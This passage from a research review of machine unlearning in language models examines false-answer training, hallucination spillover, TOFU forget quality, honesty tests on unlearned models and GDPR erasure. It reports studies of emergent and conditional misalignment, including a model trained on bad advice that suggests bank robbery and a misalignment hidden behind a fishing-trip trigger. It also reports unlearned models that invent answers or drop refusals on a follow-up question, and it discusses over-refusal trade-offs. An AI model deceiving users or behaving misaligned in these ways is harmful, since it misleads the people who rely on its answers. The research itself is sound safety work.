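Sweden text: (0.7, −0.9, 0.1, 0.1)

Norway text: (0.7, 0.1, −0.9, 0.1)

The cosine similarity of two gradients is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Here it is 0.32 / 1.32, or 0.24. It is positive because training on either text lowers the logit of "Spain". Once "Spain" has almost no probability and the two false answers have 0.5 each, the derivatives are (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0), and the similarity is −1. From then on, a step on one text undoes a step on the other. In a real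 model, these opposing steps keep disturbing weights that other facts also use.

Ye and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of actual training passages in Llama 3 8B after 100 steps of preliminary training. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages about a person had a negative similarity, compared with nearly half of pairs of false passages written independently of one another.

They then built a set of false texts without contradictions:

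1. They extracted a list of facts about the person, such as the date and place of birth, education and family.
2. A language model replaced these with false values that fit together, so that someone born in Beijing was also born in China.
3. A language model wrote 500 passages from the false list, and a program checked each passage against it. Passages that failed the check were rewritten.

With these texts, the average similarity rose to 0.694 and almost no pairs had negative similarity. Some of the rise may come from repetition, since all 500 passages restate the same short list.

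The next table shows the results of mixing the consistent texts with the original contradictory ones. These runs used different training settings from the main comparison, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Share of consistent texts | Forget score | Retain score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
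|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.510 | 0.475 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.508 | 0.484 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.503 | 0.476 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.503 | 0.482 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.508 | 0.478 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.513 | 0.441 |

Removing every contradiction made the model forget more, lowering the forget score from 0.488 to 0.376. It did not reduce the damage to the rest of the model, since the retain score barely changed and the TriviaQA score fell slightly. The forget score improved only when Ye and colleagues removed the last 10% of contradictory texts, so they conclude that even a small share is enough to spoil the training. They used one random seed throughout, so this sudden improvement needs to be replicated.

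Contradictions among false answers can't explain all the harm that training on them does to the rest of the model. AltPO trains the model on several incompatible answers to each question, yet it had the lowest Retain Cost of the three methods.

Writing consistent texts also takes extra work, and the procedure works better for facts that can be listed than for a connected story. Training is not especially slow, at about 10 minutes per person with counterfactual tuning and 11 with AltPO, compared with 2 for refusal templates and 37 for training the model to prefer a refusal.

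### Whether making things up becomes a habit

The other proposed cause is that a model trained to give false answers about one person learns to give them in general, much as refusal training can lead to over-refusal. Ye and colleagues call this hallucination spillover. For a question q from an unrelated subject with the correct answer a*, they define it as

P(f_θ(q) ≠ a*) > P(f_θ₀(q) ≠ a*)

where f_θ₀ is the original model and f_θ is the changed one. They distinguish spillover from ordinary forgetting, but the formula counts every wrong answer, whether the model has acquired a habit of invention or has simply lost the fact.

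Jin and colleagues' data give some support to the idea that training on false answers does more harm than other objectives. Training Llama to prefer false descriptions cut its TriviaQA score from 53.5 to 25.8, while gradient ascent left it at 52.5 after the same amount of forgetting. But the score did not fall when they used LoRA, or in Phi-3 Mini, which started at only 15.1.

A stricter test would compare training on false texts with training on true ones, which Ye and colleagues did not do on HaluEval. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) made this comparison with Llama models. The model trained on false texts gave invalid output on 648 of 768 simple two-way choices, but the one trained on true texts failed on all 768, repeating the same passage each time. Without the second result, the first could be mistaken for harm from misinformation.

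Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew, even when the new facts are true. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop.

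Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the model had developed a general habit of answering even when it didn't know the answer. They taught it invented facts, some about entities with realistic names and others about entities named with random codes. A general habit should develop in both cases, but even a million facts about the code-named entities did almost no harm, while learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with facts about similar things. This fits the damage to neighbouring facts in RWKU well, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall on HaluEval's general requests.

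The best evidence that a habit of giving wrong answers can spread comes from Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*. They trained Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sport, at five levels of wrongness, and trained control models on correct answers. One of the mildest errors put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one of the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. On new questions from the same subject, the models trained on errors gave answers about as wrong as those in their training data. They still assigned more probability to the true answer in multiple-choice tests, so they had not simply lost the facts. But these models were trained only on wrong answers about their subject, which pushes a model toward error much more strongly than training it on false answers about a few people.

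The effects also reached unrelated subjects. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. When the training errors were in mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. These questions mostly test for harmful or unethical replies, so they measure something broader than truthfulness.

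Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then changed one fact at a time, which is closer to unlearning. For 12 facts, they compared training on texts that only asserted a false outcome with training on texts that described a coherent world in which it had happened. The coherent texts caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on bare assertions, those that still represented the true fact more strongly were more misaligned. This suggests that error injection may carry a similar risk, since it often leaves the true fact in the middle layers. They did not test training to withhold information or preference methods such as AltPO, so the experiment does not show how the objectives rank.

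An OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), also found that training on wrong answers has wide effects. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers in one of eight fields, including law, health and science. The models became broadly misaligned, while models trained on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Unlike in *Knowingly Wrong*, subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones, so a developer can't assume that a believable false answer is safe.

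### Over-refusal and fabrication as repair problems

Ye and colleagues argue that fabrication is a more serious problem than over-refusal because it is harder to repair. They describe over-refusal as a fairly contained change in behaviour that extra training on unrelated knowledge can partly correct, and truthfulness as a core ability that developers spend heavily to improve even slightly. They did not test repairs for either problem.

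The first half of the argument has good support. Adding similar questions that the model should answer reduced over-refusal in several experiments described earlier, and broader training data raised the retain scores of most methods on SUITE. Over-refusal is also easier to find than invented answers, because a simple classifier can detect refusals, while detecting invented answers requires knowing the right ones.

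The second half is less certain, because some repairs for false answers have needed little training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that training on insecure code had made misaligned. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Some other bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels, and Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that light training can fix every kind of misalignment.

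Repairs for damaged facts look promising too. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points by penalising departures from an earlier copy of the model, much as a retain term does. In unlearning, a developer would have to limit this penalty to the retain set, because the earlier copy still outputs the removed facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, substantially reduced errors by adding a small number of known facts late in training. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) reports two techniques that reduce the misuse of a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts by 50–95%. None of these experiments started from a model trained to replace facts it had learned with false ones, so they do not settle the comparison.

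A repair can also look more complete than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its TruthfulQA score did not fall. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Further training on good examples can leave a similar gap. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless replies, GPT-4o seemed normal on ordinary prompts, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when prompts resembled the code data, about ten times the ordinary rate.

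If training on false answers about Stephen King has the same kind of effect, general tests such as HaluEval and TruthfulQA could miss it. A developer would also need to ask the model about other novelists, in the same format as the training questions.

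## Which answer is honest after a fact has been removed

After removing a fact from a model, a developer still has to decide what the model should answer when someone asks about it. Researchers judge the answer by two standards, which often disagree. The first compares the changed model with a retrained one:

1. Removing someone's data should leave the model as it would have been without that data.
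2. A model retrained without the data shows what that would have been.
3. The changed model should therefore answer as the retrained model does.

The second standard is honesty:

1. A model's answers should reflect the information it has.
2. After a successful removal, the model no longer has the fact.
3. The model should therefore say that it doesn't know, whatever the wording of the question.

Both arguments support removing the fact, but they lead to different replies. The first does not require the reply to be true, so if the retrained model would invent an address, the changed model should too. The second depends on its second premise, that the fact is no longer in the model, but the recovery experiments described earlier often found that it still was.

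### How TOFU tests for likeness to a retrained model

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) turned the first standard into a statistical test called forget quality. They created fictional authors to imitate the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Retraining a model from scratch would cost too much, so they instead used a copy of the model fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept.

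The test has three steps:

1. For each question about a removed author, GPT-4 rewords the true answer and writes five false answers in the same format. If the true answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, a false one says that she writes romance.
2. The truth ratio compares the probabilities of these answers, where |a| is the length of answer a in tokens:

R = [average over false answers of p(a_false)^(1/|a_false|)] / p(a_true)^(1/|a_true|)

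3. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the truth ratios of the changed model with those of the stand-in. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, which is the forget quality.

The exponents correct for length. The true answer is reworded because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data.

Suppose the original model gives the true answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.8 and the false answers an average of 0.2. Its truth ratio is 0.25. A model that never saw the author might give both 0.3, for a ratio of 1. If suppression goes too far, the true answer might drop to 0.01 while the false ones stay at 0.2, for a ratio of 20. Forget quality therefore penalises both too much suppression and too little. Chen and colleagues, who developed FASD, also warn against pushing the true answer to the bottom of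 the ranking, because someone could then find it by looking there.

The truth ratio seems to detect differences in training data fairly well. When Maini and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on the same authors, the models' ratios on those authors did not differ significantly (p = 0.90). When they compared versions of Llama 2 7B trained with and without 10% of the authors, the ratios did differ significantly (p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹).

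A passing score is limited evidence because it only means that the test found no difference. Small forget sets make differences easier to miss. Removing 1% of the authors leaves 40 questions to test, so the two distributions can be about 0.30 apart at their widest point and still pass at the usual 0.05 level. With 10% of the authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 0.10. Even so, all four methods that Maini and colleagues tried failed at 1%: gradient ascent, two versions of it with a retain term, and refusal templates. With larger forget sets, the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable.

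Forget quality also doesn't measure the answers a model generates. The test uses the probabilities the model assigns to sentences that the researchers supply, so a model can pass while refusing every question. In the AltPO experiments, the NPO model passed although a judge rejected most of its answers about the removed authors. Maini and colleagues themselves ask how anyone could tell whether a fact is gone from a model that always declines to discuss the person.

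### When the retrained model makes things up

A model that was never trained on a fact may give a fluent but wrong answer about it. Yuan and colleagues asked TOFU's stand-in about the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an author it was not trained on. It got both occupations wrong, answering that her father was a renowned makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. 74% of the stand-in's answers about the removed authors were invented like this. They still contained about 41% of the true answers' words on average, so a partly correct answer is poor evidence that a model was trained on the fact.

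Yuan and colleagues argue that unlearning shouldn't aim to imitate a model retrained without the removed data. Nobody can find every text that mentions a real person, so nobody can assemble the data for proper retraining or predict how the retrained model would answer. Copying the invented answers of a stand-in model also creates problems for the person who asked for removal. She can't tell whether a wrong answer about her comes from the unlearning or is a mistake the model would have made anyway, and Yuan and colleagues see a risk of litigation. If other people believe the answer, she may have to reveal the true fact to correct it. Yuan and colleagues recommend that the model avoid related content or say that it doesn't know.

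This objection is strong against using a retrained model to determine the reply, but weaker against the TOFU test, which compares whole distributions and doesn't require predicting any single answer. Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio partly because two models retrained with different random seeds can give the same sentence different probabilities. But the test still needs a model trained without the removed data for comparison, and a company that removes a real person's data from a pretrained model won't have one.

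The two standards may conflict less often than the 74% figure suggests. The stand-in's fine-tuning data contained a definite answer to every question about every author, so it probably learned to answer all such questions. A chat model that already declines questions about people it has never encountered would probably still do so after retraining. The same reply would then meet both standards.

### Refusals that disappear after one more question

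Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, define the second standard in detail. An honestly unlearned model keeps its abilities on the retain set and still expresses what it knows there. On the forget set, it loses the target knowledge, acknowledges that it lacks it, and keeps to that answer. They count three kinds of reply about the forget set as dishonest:

- The model confidently gives the removed knowledge.
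- It invents an explanation or a substitute.
- It refuses once, then drops the refusal when someone rewords the question or gently asks again.

By this definition, Eldan and Russinovich's generic replacements for Harry Potter facts are dishonest, no matter how well they hide the original facts. "Dishonest" here describes the replies, and none of the tests measures intent to deceive.

Gu and colleagues tested nine methods, mainly on the chat model Zephyr 7B, using the hazardous biology questions in WMDP. One method, IDK+AP, trains the model on refusals and adds a retain term that discourages refusing other questions. RMU, its variant BLUR, and ME+GD scramble the model's hidden states or flatten its output. The remaining five are forms of gradient ascent or NPO.

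They asked the model about 1,200 open questions and used a pattern-matching program to find the refusals. GPT-4.1 mini checked the program on 4,000 replies and agreed with 88% of the refusals the program had flagged. After each refusal, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and told the model to reply yes or no. They counted "yes" or a second refusal as keeping to its answer.

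| Model | Refused at first | Refused both times | Share of refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| ME+GD | 3.6% | 3.1% | 87% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 76% |
| RMU with refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU with ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR with ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

ReVa is Gu and colleagues' own method. They rate RMU the best existing method for removing knowledge without other damage, but the RMU model refused less often than the original model. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, the RMU model made up a description of the drug. The NPO model repeated abnormal tokens.

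Refusal training made the RMU model refuse far more often, but most of those refusals did not persist when the model was then asked whether it was sure it didn't know. The question itself may account for part of the drop. The refusals that Gu and colleagues wrote for IDK+AP included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which doesn't claim ignorance. A model that gives this reply and then answers "No" to the second question has not contradicted itself. "No" could also mean "No, I don't know". The paper's scoring rules list a bare "No" both as a refusal and as a sign that the model has changed its answer.

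A longer test, run only on ReVa, used five rounds of more natural follow-up questions. The refusal rate fell each round, from 64.0% to 51.5%, 41.2%, 31.8% and 25.5%. ReVa therefore slows the loss of refusals but does not stop it. Gu and colleagues say they want to measure what ordinary users would see when they repeat a question, and do not present this as a test against determined attackers.

### Choosing "I don't know" for the wrong reason

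Gu and colleagues also turned the hazardous questions into multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option, E. Models trained with some of the suppression methods chose E very often, which looked like an admission of ignorance. To check whether the models chose E for its meaning, Gu and colleagues replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California." A model that had chosen E for its meaning should then stop choosing it. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

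| Model | Chose E: "I don't know" | Chose E: California weather |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| NPO | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| SimNPO (simplified NPO) | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| IDK+AP | 9.8% | 1.9% |

NPO and SimNPO chose option E just as often when its text was about the weather instead of "I don't know". The original model and IDK+AP mostly stopped choosing it, so their choice of "I don't know" depended on its meaning. But IDK+AP chose "I don't know" slightly less often than the original model did, although it was trained on refusals.

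In a second check, on Zephyr, Gu and colleagues shuffled the extra option among all five positions. The NPO-trained model then chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather option 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. They argue that gradient ascent and NPO teach the model to avoid the letters A to D, which leaves E. These models had also lost most of their other abilities. NPO cut the number of general-knowledge questions that Zephyr answered correctly from 1,591 to 53. Without such a control, a high refusal rate can therefore make a damaged model look honest.

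### Training towards an internal state of refusal

ReVa, short for refusal-vector alignment, changes the model's hidden states so that questions about removed knowledge resemble questions that the model can't answer. It starts from a model that RMU or a similar method has already changed:

1. The researchers write 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. A system prompt tells the model to admit uncertainty.
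2. At each layer, they record the hidden state at the last token before the answer begins, then average it over the 20 questions. This gives a refusal vector r for each layer.
3. They train the model on forget texts to move the hidden states h at a chosen layer towards a multiple of r:

L = average over tokens of ‖h − c · r‖²

The loss has the same form as RMU's, with the refusal vector in place of a random one. A heavily weighted retain term protects other knowledge. Layer 18 of Zephyr's 32 layers worked best, and training changed only one group of MLP weights over at most 150 steps. Training took about 6 minutes, compared with 211 for IDK+AP.

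After ReVa, the model answered 30.6% of the four-option hazardous questions correctly, compared with 64.7% for the original model and 25% for guessing. It answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, one more than the original. Without RMU first, the model refused only 2.4% of the hazardous questions after the same training and still answered 64.7% of the multiple-choice versions correctly. ReVa therefore teaches a model to refuse after another method has disrupted the knowledge.

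The ReVa model still falls short of its designers' definition of honesty. Even in the first round, it did not refuse about 39% of the open questions. In the multiple-choice test, it rarely chose "I don't know" (7.2% of the time in one of the paper's tables and 3.2% in another), although its answers were little better than chance. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that it refuses in conversation but guesses when given options.

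### When "I don't know" is false

Abstaining seems more honest than inventing an answer, but only if the reply matches the knowledge the model retains. After IDK+AP training, Llama 3 8B still answered 70.7% of the hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 71.1% before. If it answered those questions with "I don't know", the statement would usually be false. "I can't provide information about that" would be closer to the truth.

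The next table compares possible replies to a question about a woman's home address.

| Reply | The address is still in the model | The address is gone |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | False | True |
| "I can't share that" | True, if the company has decided to withhold it | True, but suggests that there is something to share |
| An invented address | False | False, apart from a lucky guess |
| Gibberish | Makes no claim | Makes no claim |

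A developer therefore has to know how well the removal worked before choosing a refusal. If the model picks the right address from a list of four far more often than chance, or gives it when someone rewords the question, "I don't know" is plainly false. If the address comes back only after further training on related data, people could reasonably disagree about whether the model still knew it, although in ordinary use the model would behave as though it did not.

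"I can't share that" is the safer answer when the tests are inconclusive, because it is true whether or not the model still has the fact. However, users can't tell from it whether asking again is pointless.

The most informative reply would be that the company removed the address at the woman's request. That could be true, but it would tell everyone who asks that she made the request.

### What a refusal discloses

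If a model refuses only for people who asked for removal, each refusal identifies one of them, as noted earlier. Refusing for other people too makes each refusal less revealing. Suppose one private person in 10,000 has asked a company to remove a phone number, and the model refuses to give the number of everyone who asked. If it also refuses for 1% of other people, the chance that a given refusal reflects a request is

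0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. If it refuses for half of the others, the chance drops to about 1 in 5,000.

A company could train the model to answer "I don't give out private phone numbers" when asked for anyone's number, whether or not it has the number. This causes some over-refusal, since some people want others to find their number. The approach also works less well for facts that the model normally discusses freely, such as a politician's past jobs, because users will notice if the model answers questions about every politician except one.

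Avoiding refusals does not necessarily keep a removal secret. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell an unlearned model from its original by its outputs. They used RMU and NPO to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge from four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They trained the classifiers on replies to hazardous questions and to questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, then tested them on replies to new questions from both sources and to ordinary conversation.

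NPO was easy to detect. For Zephyr, a classifier given only the text was right 99–100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This held even on unrelated prompts, because NPO had made the model's answers worse in general. RMU was harder to detect from text, as the table shows.

| Model changed with RMU | Hazardous questions | General knowledge | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
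| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% |
| Yi 34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

For Zephyr, accuracy was 91% on hazardous questions but only 54% on general knowledge. Classifiers that used the model's final activations were at least 98% accurate for all four models on a mixture of hazardous and general questions. Chen, Pal and colleagues also used measures such as the entropy of the model's predictions to infer whether a prompt concerned the removed subject. They were right more than 70% of the time, which could help an attacker narrow down what the developer had removed.

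These results probably overstate the risk to one person who asks for one fact to be removed. The developers removed a whole field of knowledge, which changes a model more than removing a phone number would. The classifiers also learned from the original model's replies, which an outsider may not have. A classifier trained on Zephyr's activations recognised RMU in the Qwen and Yi models about 99% of the time, but one trained on Llama's did no better than chance on Qwen and only slightly better than chance on the others. Chen, Pal and colleagues did not test refusals or false answers, so their study does not show whether a fluent false answer hides a removal, as supporters of error injection argue.

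### Erasure and accuracy in data-protection law

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, and Article 5(1)(d) requires a company to keep the personal data it processes accurate. A false answer about a living person can cause problems under both articles.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, explained how the GDPR applies to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Regulators should treat a model as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract the personal data used to train it, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. They should consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

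This makes the recovery experiments relevant to the law. A company that published the weights of a model edited by error injection would struggle to argue that a woman's old address was gone, since after some of these edits someone with the weights can still recover nearly every fact from the intermediate layers. A company that offers only a chat service would have a stronger case.

The EDPB suggests a possible safeguard in which companies replace names and email addresses in the training set with fake ones before training. The resulting text is about no particular person. Error injection, by contrast, keeps the woman's real name and attaches a false address to it.

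The opinion also lists output filters and "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data" as extra measures that a company can offer when it weighs its interests against people's rights. It does not say that these measures satisfy a request for erasure. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase the data concerned, and in some cases the whole dataset or the model itself. Regulators can consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

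Two complaints about ChatGPT's accuracy came from noyb, a digital-rights group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems. They reflect noyb's interpretation of the law, which a regulator might not share. The first concerned Schrems's own date of birth. According to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024), he asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from getting it wrong, and OpenAI told him this was impossible. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the company said it could only block certain prompts.

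The second complaint, which noyb announced in March 2025 (*AI hallucinations*, 2025), was far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who has never faced a criminal accusation, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely said he had murdered his children. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* adds that the answer got the age gap between his sons roughly right. Mixing real personal details with an invention makes the invention more believable. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that online search had since made it more accurate.

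People disagree about whether stopping the false output is enough. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, argues in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* that companies can't simply hide false information from users while still processing it internally. *Ghosts in the algorithm*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, supports the Hamburg and UK regulators' focus on what a system outputs.

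The choice between these views matters for refusals. If only outputs count, a model that answers "I can't share her address" has said nothing inaccurate, whatever its weights contain. On Sardeli's view, a refusal would not excuse false information left in the model. A true address left in the weights raises a different objection, which is that the company has not erased it.

An injected false address does badly whether the test is based on outputs or on weights, because the model outputs the false address and may still have the true one in its weights. The company would also have a weaker excuse than OpenAI had in Schrems's case. OpenAI said it could not prevent the wrong date of birth, whereas a company that uses error injection produces the false address on purpose.
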